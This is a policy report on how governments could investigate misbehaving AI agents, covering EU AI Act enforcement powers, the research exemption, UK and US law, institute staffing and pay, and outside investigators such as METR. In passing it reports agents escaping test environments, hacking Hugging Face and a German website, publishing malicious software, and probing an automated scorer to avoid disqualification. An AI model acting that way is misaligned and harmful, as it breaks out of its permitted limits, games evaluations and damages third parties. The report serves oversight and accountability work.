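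The Commission can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives an incomplete answer. Anthropic's first search of its test logs missed the January incident. A binding request would have given the company a stronger reason to search widely the first time, and perhaps a reason to take longer.

The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* (European Commission), after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so if the documents it requested are insufficient, or to investigate a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. In the second case it doesn't have to request documents first, and it can act particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 outside experts who advise the office.

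The article mentions access through the ordinary programming interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), adopted in July, makes clear how much that can include:

- the model's weights, and the machines that host it;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running, which would probably cover activations;
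- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, which matter to investigators who want to re-run a model hundreds of times. It can also make the provider stop logging investigators' activity. The provider must not impose constraints that seriously hamper the evaluation, so it would probably have to switch off any filters that did so. On paper, these powers go well beyond the access AISI had in October, which went no further than the full chain of thought.

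The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call or from a standing list, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The Commission lists Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents from inside the company, as a member of the panel. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts between that expert and a provider over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it may count against some of the most experienced investigators because developers have hired them.

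Once the Commission has enough information, it can ask a provider under *Article 93* to fix a problem, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it (European Commission). Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. His claim contradicts the article, which lists restriction, withdrawal and recall. His doubt about the practical effect is better founded, because people in Europe might still reach a withdrawn model over the internet.

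*Article 101* (European Commission) allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include refusing access to a model. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These articles give investigators no power to enter a developer's offices, question its engineers or order it to preserve records. An investigator can demand a log but cannot obtain it if the company has already deleted it in the ordinary course of business.

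### How long the steps could take

The Act leaves most deadlines to the Commission. The times below are therefore estimates for an urgent case, except for the 21 days.

| Step | What has to come first | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Nothing, though the office may hold talks with the provider | Several days to a few weeks for an answer |
| Evaluate the model | Consulting the AI Board, then a decision that specifies the access and the deadline | Two to four weeks before testing starts |
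| Emergency order | Urgency, and initial evidence that the provider broke the Act | Days, if the evidence is clear |
| Order to fix or withdraw the model | For a fix, normally an evaluation that raised serious concern; a chance for the provider to comment | Several weeks after the evaluation |
| Fine | Preliminary findings, then at least 21 days for the provider to reply | Many months, longer with an appeal |

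If a model on sale in Europe started deleting its customers' files, the Commission could demand transcripts that week and consult the AI Board at the same time, on the ground that the model poses a wide risk. To act that quickly, it could not wait for a regular board meeting. The board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet again in early March (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Act requires only consultation, so an exchange of emails might be enough.

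A company can ask for more time, and the Commission must weigh the request against the effect on its investigation. Companies also have procedural rights under an older EU product safety law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an order, except in urgent cases.

The emergency order is the fastest tool, and the regulation explicitly allows the Commission to use it to keep a model off the market. It could stop the damage long before anyone understood the cause. The Commission would need only initial evidence of a breach, but it would still have to identify a rule that the provider had probably broken, and a model can do something alarming even when its provider has followed every rule.

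Investigators would also need time after getting access. AISI took about eleven weeks to get from its first incident report to its explanation, with cooperative developers and its own transcripts. At that pace, a European investigation that obtained everything in the first month might not finish until the fourth.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before its powers began, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal demands for information to providers of general-purpose models. MLex reported that more than 30 companies received one. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, noted that the document was titled "Simple request for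 information" but was not all that simple.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests about the incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This became public on 14 October in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission then asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor, Uuk wrote.

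On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

That was 19 weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because the powers did not exist in July and the office was using them for the first time. But the questions that have become public are mostly about the companies' compliance and the extent of the damage, and none are about why the agents did what they did. The Commission may have asked that privately, or it may be satisfied with the companies' published explanations.

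A formal investigation is a step towards a fine, and opening one would not by itself help to explain the agents' behaviour. The July regulation lets the Commission use its other powers before opening an investigation, so the AI Office could have sought access to a model at any time since August. In November three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders to ask for evaluations as the next step. According to Uuk, they complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' declarations about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations.

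### The research exemption

The Commission may be cautious for a legal reason. In the text reproduced by ETO, a project that collects AI laws, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it is "placed on the market or put into service". The agents that broke out in the summer were taking part in tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Scannell told Euronews the Act "very clearly" does not cover such activity and that its drafters never imagined an agent escaping from a test.

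His argument is strongest for the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI never planned to release it, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Anthropic's case is more mixed, because the exemption would not cover a model that a company was already selling in the EU when it ran the test.

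In September the Commission told MLex that using a model inside the company might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. One of the Act's explanatory passages gives this some support. It exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that helps to write the company's products might not qualify. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, found the Commission's answer too vague to give companies legal certainty.

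In October an unnamed official gave Euronews a different reason. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but added that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, but the exemption itself contains no condition about escape or effects on the market.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". A lawyer for the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agent reached the open internet. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does deliberately, to gather data on a system outside the laboratory, and both companies thought, or intended, that their tests were closed. Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act could not be read as creating "a regulatory black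 hole" for escaped agents.

The Commission may not need to win this argument to investigate. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a company sells a related model in Europe, the AI Office can also evaluate that model without addressing the exemption. The office would learn whether customers face the same behaviour, but it would learn less about why the research model attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI blames a training run that contributed to that model in particular.

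The exemption therefore matters most for incidents inside a developer, where outsiders already have the least information. Lagodinsky said that if a broad reading of the exemption proved correct, the Act would need updating, because the risk begins when the technology exists, not when the public can buy it. By then there had been another incident, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website, MLex reported in September.

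### The United Kingdom

In its manifesto for the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July said the government would seek suitable legislation. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. No such law was in force when AISI missed Mythos 5.1 almost two years later.

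Other British authorities have general powers to obtain information. Police investigating a hack can ask a court to order the production of records, and the data protection regulator can demand information about how a company handles personal data. AISI could advise either. But the police would need to suspect a crime, the regulator would need a question about personal data, and neither could easily force an American company to let a British institute run its model.

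A statute would have to solve the problems the EU has faced. It would need to cover models that companies use internally, because those caused some of the worst incidents of 2026. It would also need a penalty that matters to companies whose largest market is elsewhere. Making the existing commitments binding would achieve little, because the published ones are too vague for a court to enforce.

### The United States

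Developers give the US federal government access to frontier models voluntarily, and the June executive order did not change that. Proposals in Congress would put the US centre into statute or require evaluations. One of them, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Putting the centre into statute would keep each new Commerce Secretary from renaming and redirecting it, but would not oblige developers to hand over their models.

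The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a new testing programme in the Department of Energy. They would have to supply their code, training data and weights on request, and pay at least $1 million for each day they were in breach. For an investigator, this would be the most useful power in any of the American proposals, because it includes training data. But the bill was written to test models before deployment, and it would give the power to the Department of Energy rather than to the centre that already tests frontier models.

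Any bill that the present Congress does not pass lapses in early January 2027. Democrats have won both chambers of the next Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. That may improve the chances of a compulsory scheme, although the president could still veto it. Several states have passed laws on incident reports and audits, but none gives the federal centre access to a model.

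The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used its existing powers to demand information from AI companies. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised by Bot Mutiny. Later that month Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, a power that the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not provide. If a company refuses a demand, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it.

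The FTC is investigating whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. The investigation could uncover internal warnings that a voluntary one would not. However, the agency has no institute for testing frontier models. Its lawyers could read the transcript in which Mythos 5 reasoned its way to publishing malicious software, but they would need someone else to do the resampling. The US centre has the skills to help, but nobody has announced that it will, and it depends on the goodwill of the companies the FTC is investigating.

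### Compelled and voluntary access compared

AISI explained its July incident in about twelve weeks by agreement, while the Commission was still reading replies after nineteen weeks. AISI had a head start because it had run the agents itself and already held the transcripts. Still, the comparison shows that a willing developer can provide access faster than a regulator can draft a decision. A legal deadline helps when the developer is unwilling, because without one the regulator may wait indefinitely.

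No institute has announced voluntary access to a closed model's weights, activations or training records, but the EU regulation names or plausibly covers all of them. The AI Office has not yet ordered a company to provide such access, so nobody knows whether a company would comply, go to court or stop selling the model in Europe. American officials might also object. In September the White House asked developers to hold models back from AISI, and the companies could agree because they had no duty to give Britain access. The EU articles make no exception for a provider whose own government objects.

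Secrecy also differs between compulsory and voluntary investigations. A developer that hosts its model for a voluntary investigation could in principle read every query and guess what the investigators suspect. The EU can switch off logging, which removes that risk. In return, the Commission and its experts must protect business secrets. If the Commission thinks the public interest outweighs a company's claim of secrecy, the company has one week to object, and the Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision. An institute that relies on a developer's cooperation has to negotiate such disclosures, as AISI did when it agreed with Anthropic on who could read the unredacted transcripts.

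The best argument for the voluntary approach is that it can encourage companies to cooperate. A formal request has to specify the information required, so investigators can only ask for things they know or suspect exist. Anthropic disclosed, without being ordered to, that it had trained a second version of Mythos 5 and had not released it. A European official could have obtained this information by asking for "all versions of the model", but might not have thought to ask. Companies may also tell as little as possible to a regulator that can fine them. Anthropic shared full transcripts with AISI, which cannot fine anyone, in the same months that the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary documents inadequate.

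The case for compelling access is strongest when a developer knows why its model misbehaved but does not want to say, because officials cannot rely on its goodwill. Even a rarely used power can be useful, because a company that expects an order has more reason to cooperate voluntarily. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand information as the foundation of the whole system, since the office cannot judge compliance without reliable facts about how models were trained.

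A regulator that obtains a model's weights by order still needs staff who can run and examine them. Before the powers took effect, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported, and those 40 also had to supervise every other company covered by the rules.

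## Staff numbers, budgets and the pay gap

AISI has by far the most people who could diagnose a misbehaving model, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers, and about 40 people work in the unit that would use them. CAISSI gets about $10 million a year, enough for perhaps 28 people. All three pay a good researcher much less than a frontier developer would.

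### Headcounts and budgets

| Body | All staff | Technical staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 100 (mid-2026) | £66 million a year, about $89 million (mid-2026) |
| CAISSI | About 28 (estimate) | About 25 (estimate) | $10 million a year (fiscal 2026) |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 (about June 2026) | Most of the 40 or more in its safety unit (about June 2026) | €46.5 million at the start, not an annual figure |

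Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 250 employees that August, around 90 of them technical. AISI has since put its technical staff at more than 100. The New York Times was probably counting only technical staff when it wrote of "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026. The other staff work on policy, strategy and operations, and an investigation would also need some of them to negotiate with the developer.

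HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million in October but gave no period, so the annual increase is unclear. The money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, but by less than 20% if spread over ten.

The AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In May 2024, Eunews (2024) reported a plan for 140 staff. A year later the office had 100 and was aiming for 140 by the end of 2025, according to Euronews (2025). It passed 140 by about June 2026, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave the European Parliament that figure, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. An undated European Commission page still lists "more than 125" staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants,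 but that figure is probably out of date.

Virkkunen counted more than 40 people in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. About a month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. The difference could be due to a few departures or a different way of counting support staff.

The Commission is hiring more staff. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that 38 additional people would monitor AI companies. *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* (Nair, 2026) described 40 posts in early September, probably part of the same expansion. The safety unit would nearly double if all the new staff joined it. However, Transformer found that hiring at the office took several months, so few of them are likely to be at work before 2027.

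Even then the office would be smaller than some of its supporters want. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. In a report summarised by Lawfare, the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* in October that the Commission was being criticised over both the resourcing and the pace of enforcement.

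The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, India and France are harder to compare, because most share people and money with their host organisations and a headcount depends on who is included. Australia's government set aside A$29.9 million for its institute in 2025. Canada's announced C$50 million over five years in 2024, or C$10 million a year, part of which pays for research elsewhere. An institute of that size could contribute a few specialists to someone else's investigation but could hardly run a long one alone.

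### Why the US budget has several figures

Published figures for the US centre's current budget include $10 million, $11 million and $15 million, and each has a reasonable explanation.

Congress provided the $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported that the centre had received the same amount in each of the two previous years. The $10 million is a small part of the $55 million that NIST received for AI research and measurement, according to a letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies (ARI, 2026). NIST therefore has other AI staff who could help the centre in an emergency, though they work on different problems.

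The $11 million comes from NIST's request for fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a plan to increase the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, but does not explain the extra million in the starting figure. It may be a share of the agency's general costs.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the centre's annual budget at $15 million. That includes $5 million a year from a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund made to the centre over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan period is over, so $15 million is a poor guide to what the centre can spend now. ABC News was still reporting $10 million a year in November 2026.

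The proposals for later years differ much more. A House bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, and he offered, then withdrew, an amendment for that sum. IFP estimates that a minimal centre would cost $26 million and that one able to do everything the administration has assigned to it would cost $84 million. The United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain as a share of total government spending.

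Congress may not provide even the $28 million. The centre's money comes out of NIST's laboratory budget, and Gates and Szakal report that the House has proposed $725.4 million for the laboratories in fiscal 2027, down 14% from $843.9 million. If that cut passes, any increase for the centre might have to come from other laboratories.

More money would not necessarily buy the ability to investigate incidents. IFP's $84 million covers building and running tests, monitoring foreign AI, writing standards and advising officials, with no separate sum for finding out why a model misbehaved. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) lists the specialists the centre wanted in March, including software engineers, AI researchers, and experts in hacking, biology and measurement. Many of them would be useful in an investigation, but the listed projects also do not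 include studying why a model disobeys its instructions.

### What a researcher can earn

| Employer | Pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders | May 2026 |
| US government, top of the ordinary scale | $195,200 in Washington | 2025 |
| EU AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000 in recent advertisements, with little tax | Autumn 2025 |
| Frontier developers | Often $1 million or more in total; hundreds of millions in a few cases | Autumn 2025 |

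The British and American pay ceilings are almost identical, so pay alone can't explain why AISI has several times as many technical staff as CAISSI. AISI's bigger budget probably matters more, because it can afford many more people at the top of its pay scale.

The EU range compares much better after tax. At 2025–26 rates, British income tax and national insurance would leave someone on £145,000 with roughly £89,000, or about $119,000. A recruit at the top of the AI Office's range may therefore take home nearly as much as a well-paid researcher in London, though one at the bottom would not. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector.

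The gap with the developers is much larger. A $1 million package is about five times the top salary at AISI or on the ordinary US scale. Some of this is shares, which can lose value but have mostly risen in recent years. Government jobs usually come with better pensions. The New York Times reported that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. Ian Hogarth, now AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest.

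The best evidence of what the same people could earn elsewhere also comes from AISI. The New York Times reported that many of its staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. This evidence covers only people who accepted the lower salary, and there is no count of those who considered it and joined a developer instead.

### The rules and the ways around them

Most white-collar US federal employees are on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades. Federal law caps the scale at the salary of a particular rank of political appointee, and agencies cannot exceed that cap for someone with scarce skills. IFP assumes in its budget that the centre's scientists and engineers need pay at or above the top grade. For senior researchers and team leaders, it recommends a special scale for senior scientists or the "excepted service", a category of jobs outside the normal competitive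 hiring rules. These routes help a little, but the senior scientists' scale was itself capped at about $226,000 in 2025, less than a quarter of a $1 million package.

Federal hiring is awkward in other ways. A NIST notice for an AI research scientist at the centre required US citizenship, an application through the government's jobs website, and a résumé of no more than two pages. Reviewers would ignore any further pages, so an experienced researcher might have to leave out relevant work. The centre also has looser arrangements, such as the guest researcher posts offered in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The centre has offices in San Francisco and Washington, so a researcher leaving a developer may not have to move.

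The EU's hiring is limited more by who can apply. Transformer reported that AI Office staff must be EU citizens, and that informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities slows hiring further. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that the pool of European AI experts is very small and that many prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

Euronews reported that EU rules allow institutions to hire non-Europeans under certain conditions. The Commission used that exception in 2023 to appoint an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief economist for competition, but she withdrew after a political backlash. The Commission later said it would prefer a European as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. Officials have good reason to avoid the exception for a post that involves judging American companies.

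The Commission has had some success with special recruitment. In 2024 it hired 27 "technology specialists" for the office over two rounds, and its safety unit attracted a researcher from Oxford and RAND, another from Google and a third from AISI. So a determined official can hire good people on EU terms, but the process is slow, and some candidates have taken other jobs while waiting.

AISI has the most freedom over pay and hiring. It can pay more than a typical civil service job, and it advertises that many of its technical roles are open to people of nearly all nationalities. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who runs the team that attacks models' safeguards, went there after Harvard instead of to San Francisco. CAISI could not have given the equivalent federal job to a young British researcher.

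People join AISI for reasons besides pay. Some staff described their work to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty". They can study several competitors' models with the filters off, which no developer can offer, and a 25-year-old can lead a team whose findings reach ministers. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, told Congress in July that the US centre also needed to attract talented people for tours of duty, and that this required money.

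The offer probably appeals most to people early in their careers, academics, and people who have already made money in the industry. AISI seems to have recruited all three. The hardest to recruit may be mid-career engineers who have trained large models, have mortgages, and would be giving up several million dollars. Their experience is the most useful for tracing a behaviour back to training, the step where AISI's October investigation got stuck.

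### What one diagnosis would cost

No institute has published how many people an investigation takes. Six researchers signed AISI's October report, and others must have helped with the machines, the first review of the transcripts and the negotiations with Anthropic. The assumption here is that a diagnosis takes ten technical people, a project manager and a lawyer twelve weeks. Six of the technical people might run experiments, two rebuild the environment in which the incident happened, and two collect and check the logs.

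IFP estimates that a US federal expert costs about $350,000 a year, made up of a $195,200 salary and about $155,000 in benefits and overheads. At that rate, twelve people working for twelve weeks would cost about $970,000. AISI's total would be almost the same, about £720,000, if everyone earned £145,000 and benefits and overheads were the same proportion of salary.

That is about 1% of AISI's annual budget and nearly 10% of CAISI's. At the midpoint of the AI Office's advertised pay range, the team would cost around $440,000. These sums leave out computing, which can be expensive.

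The cost would rise to about $2.8 million if the ten technical people received annual packages of $1 million, and to about $7.4 million if they received $3 million. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the damage a dangerous agent could do, so a government that could hire such people for exactly twelve weeks would have little reason to hesitate.

A government has to keep researchers on staff between incidents. Ten researchers on $1 million packages would cost more than $11 million a year, which exceeds CAISI's entire allocation. AISI could afford ten, but its other 90 technical staff would notice the difference in pay. Paying all 100 that much would take over $100 million, more than AISI's whole budget of about $89 million.

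A cheaper option would be to pay a few leaders market rates. Raising two salaries from $195,000 to $1 million would cost an extra $1.6 million a year, about 2% of AISI's budget but 16% of CAISSI's. Neither government has announced such a plan, and colleagues and newspapers might object. The raises would still probably help an investigation more than ten extra junior staff would, because experienced people know which experiment to run first.

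The share of staff matters more than the cost.

| Body | Technical staff | One incident (10 people) | Two at once (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 100 | 10% | 20% |
| EU AI Office's safety unit | 40, counting everyone | 25% | 50% |
| CAISSI | About 25 | 40% | 80% |

The last row is the least certain. Dividing the $10 million by $350,000 a person gives about 28 people, less three or four support staff. The true number could be lower because the centre also pays for computers and contractors, or higher if many employees are junior or somebody else pays their salaries.

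AISI is less well staffed for an investigation than the first row suggests, because many of its 100 people have no background in diagnosing agents. Some study chemical and biological weapons, and others study how chatbots influence people. If a quarter of the staff have the right background, one investigation would occupy 40% of that quarter. AISI seems to think it needs more such people. In October, its job page listed only eight openings, one of which invited technical people interested in controls and forensics for AI agents.

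### Departures

Each resignation takes a larger share of a small institute's staff. ABC News reported in November that the US centre had lost staff, without saying how many, and it had no permanent director. On the estimate above, three departures would remove an eighth of its technical staff. If one of the three was the only person who knew how to replay a transcript with edited notes, the centre would have to relearn the method during the next incident.

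The institutes also recruit from one another. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts found by Transformer. The office's safety unit had hired Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. These moves spread skills between governments, which helps if the institutes work together, but they do not increase the total number of investigators.

AISI's leadership changed considerably in 2026. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May, and by 30 November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In October the institute was inviting interest in the post of research director.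 It still published a careful investigation that month, and losing two or three of the report's six authors would probably have hurt it more than the leadership changes did.

Tours of duty involve planned turnover. If people stay for two years and each post then stands empty for six months, it is vacant 20% of the time. If hiring takes two months, the figure falls to 8%, and a team of ten is missing about one person on average instead of two. Faster hiring may therefore be worth as much to the AI Office as a modest pay rise, and it would cost less.

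AISI's 100 scenarios and the software that runs them should still work after the staff who created them leave. The judgment behind them, such as knowing when to distrust a model's account of itself, is harder to hand over. An institute can preserve that judgment by having new staff work with experienced staff on a real investigation, provided the experienced staff stay long enough.

### Whether a small team is enough

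The investigations of the summer and autumn suggest that a few capable people can learn a lot if they have the full transcripts. Three outsiders worked inside OpenAI, and six researchers signed AISI's report. Both groups lacked training records, and 50 more people would not have given them access.

AI assistance strengthens this argument. Anthropic's AI agents finished their first search of its test runs in a day. Human researchers could not have read as much in that time. If AI halved the technical staff needed for an investigation from ten to five, the team would be 5% of AISI's technical staff, 20% of CAISI's and about 13% of the EU unit.

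AI would save less work at the stages where people have to persuade or decide. An AI agent can run a thousand resampled transcripts overnight, but a person still has to get the model from the developer and tell a minister whether it is safe to leave running. Anthropic's quick search also missed the January incident, and its first explanation was wrong. A small team that relies on AI to do the reading can reach a mistaken conclusion faster, and has fewer people free to check it.

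Incidents also arrive close together. By September 2026 there had been the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's four cases, AISI's own case, and the attack by OpenAI's models on a German website. If Anthropic's four cases are treated as one investigation, a single team spending twelve weeks on each investigation would have needed 48 weeks to complete them in turn. A developer might have replaced a model twice before the team reached it. Some of the work would overlap, since several of the incidents involved similar tests and one model, Mythos 5, featured in two of the four investigations.

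AISI worked on its own case during unusually favourable months, because it had paused its riskiest security tests, which probably freed some of the people who normally run them. In an ordinary autumn, investigators would have had to abandon tests of new models, which developers were releasing every few weeks.

In October, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the country's factory inspectorate began in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan called this a modest beginning, insufficient for the task. Those inspectors could leave some mills for another year, but an institute with one investigation team cannot postpone investigating a second misbehaving agent in the same way if that agent is still running.

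On these numbers, AISI could probably handle two incidents at once by delaying other work, if the incidents needed different specialists. The AI Office would have to move half of its safety unit off supervising more than 30 companies. CAISSI would have almost nobody left to test new models, and it could not handle a third incident even with all of its technical staff.

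## Secondments, outside investigators and help from other institutes

An institute short of investigators can try to borrow them from the misbehaving model's developer, whose staff know the model best. It can also look to outside groups. A few nonprofits, chiefly METR, have already studied incidents from inside the companies, and other governments' institutes do similar testing. METR is the most likely source of help because it already works with both AISI and the EU AI Office. But the companies must agree to the confidentiality terms of its access, and none of the terms announced so far allows it to share what it sees with a government.

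### People from the developers

In a secondment, an employee works temporarily for another organisation and then returns to the original employer, which often keeps paying the salary. None of the three main institutes is known to have a standing scheme for borrowing staff from a frontier developer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) instead hires people from developers outright. In mid-2026 it listed Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, as its chief technology officer. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

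General government staffing schemes could serve the same purpose. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits, usually for up to two years, but not from businesses. CAISI could therefore borrow a nonprofit's researcher more easily than an Anthropic engineer. The US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office launched in December 2025, does take managers on leave from technology companies, and its partners include OpenAI, Google and xAI, but it staffs government technology projects generally. The European Commission can borrow "seconded national experts", mostly from member states' public bodies, so a French agency could lend the AI Office an evaluator.

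Developer staff can help an investigation because they know what to ask for. Someone who had built training tasks at Anthropic might have told AISI's October investigators which training records to request. But former staff usually still owe their old employer confidentiality, so they might be able to suggest a question without being free to answer it. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left a laboratory two years ago knows how it trained models that are no longer on sale.

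Loyalty is harder to judge than financial interest, and it can bias a person for or against a developer, since some people leave a developer because they distrust it. If a secondee holds $2 million of the developer's shares, an official finding that cut the company's value by 10% would cost that person $200,000, slightly more than AISI's top salary for anyone below its senior leaders. Ian Hogarth could sell his Anthropic stake, but a secondee who is still earning shares from the developer cannot remove the conflict as easily.

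Ordinary civil service rules cover many conflicts of interest. US federal employees commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Under US ethics rules, they should also stay off matters involving anyone they worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, though an ethics official can authorise an exception. British civil servants must declare relevant interests, and for up to two years after leaving, some need permission to take outside jobs. EU officials face a similar two-year check.

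Because the field has so few companies, these rules can keep researchers off the cases they know most about. A researcher who joined an institute from Anthropic in June 2026 and had to stay off the company's models for a year could not have worked on Anthropic's own incidents or most of the AISI case. The same person could have worked on the Hugging Face breach, but would have known less about OpenAI's training than about Anthropic's.

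Movement back to industry raises a similar worry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Nothing suggests that this affected Kelly's work in government, but an investigator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it. A long ban on such jobs would reduce the temptation, but it would also put off applicants who would already be taking a large pay cut and expect to return to industry.

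American air accident investigation offers a workable compromise. The National Transportation Safety Board lets the manufacturer and the airline help gather facts because their engineers understand the aircraft, but it does the analysis and decides the probable cause without them. An institute could likewise have a developer's engineers explain log formats and rebuild the test environment, then exclude them when its own staff choose among explanations. It would still need enough staff to do that analysis.

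### METR's incident investigations

METR takes no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use. Its website lists 27 technical staff, about as many as CAISSI probably has. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is seven times CAISSI's annual allocation, although the commitments may cover several years.

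Its only published incident investigation is the one Wijk and colleagues carried out at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI originally offered them two days on its premises, from 29 to 31 July, and then invited them back twice in August. On the second visit, the team clarified how OpenAI had put its data together. On the third, it received a fuller set of transcripts because it had used its draft to point out gaps. The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts showing the full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another.

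The team estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. It concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to generate the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. Three people produced this explanation, the kind an institute would want, in less than a month. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

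OpenAI set the dates the outside investigators could examine and could redact anything that was not public. It let them publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, though their private report to the company had more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others. They were allowed to say where redactions had removed something important, and they identified some cases.

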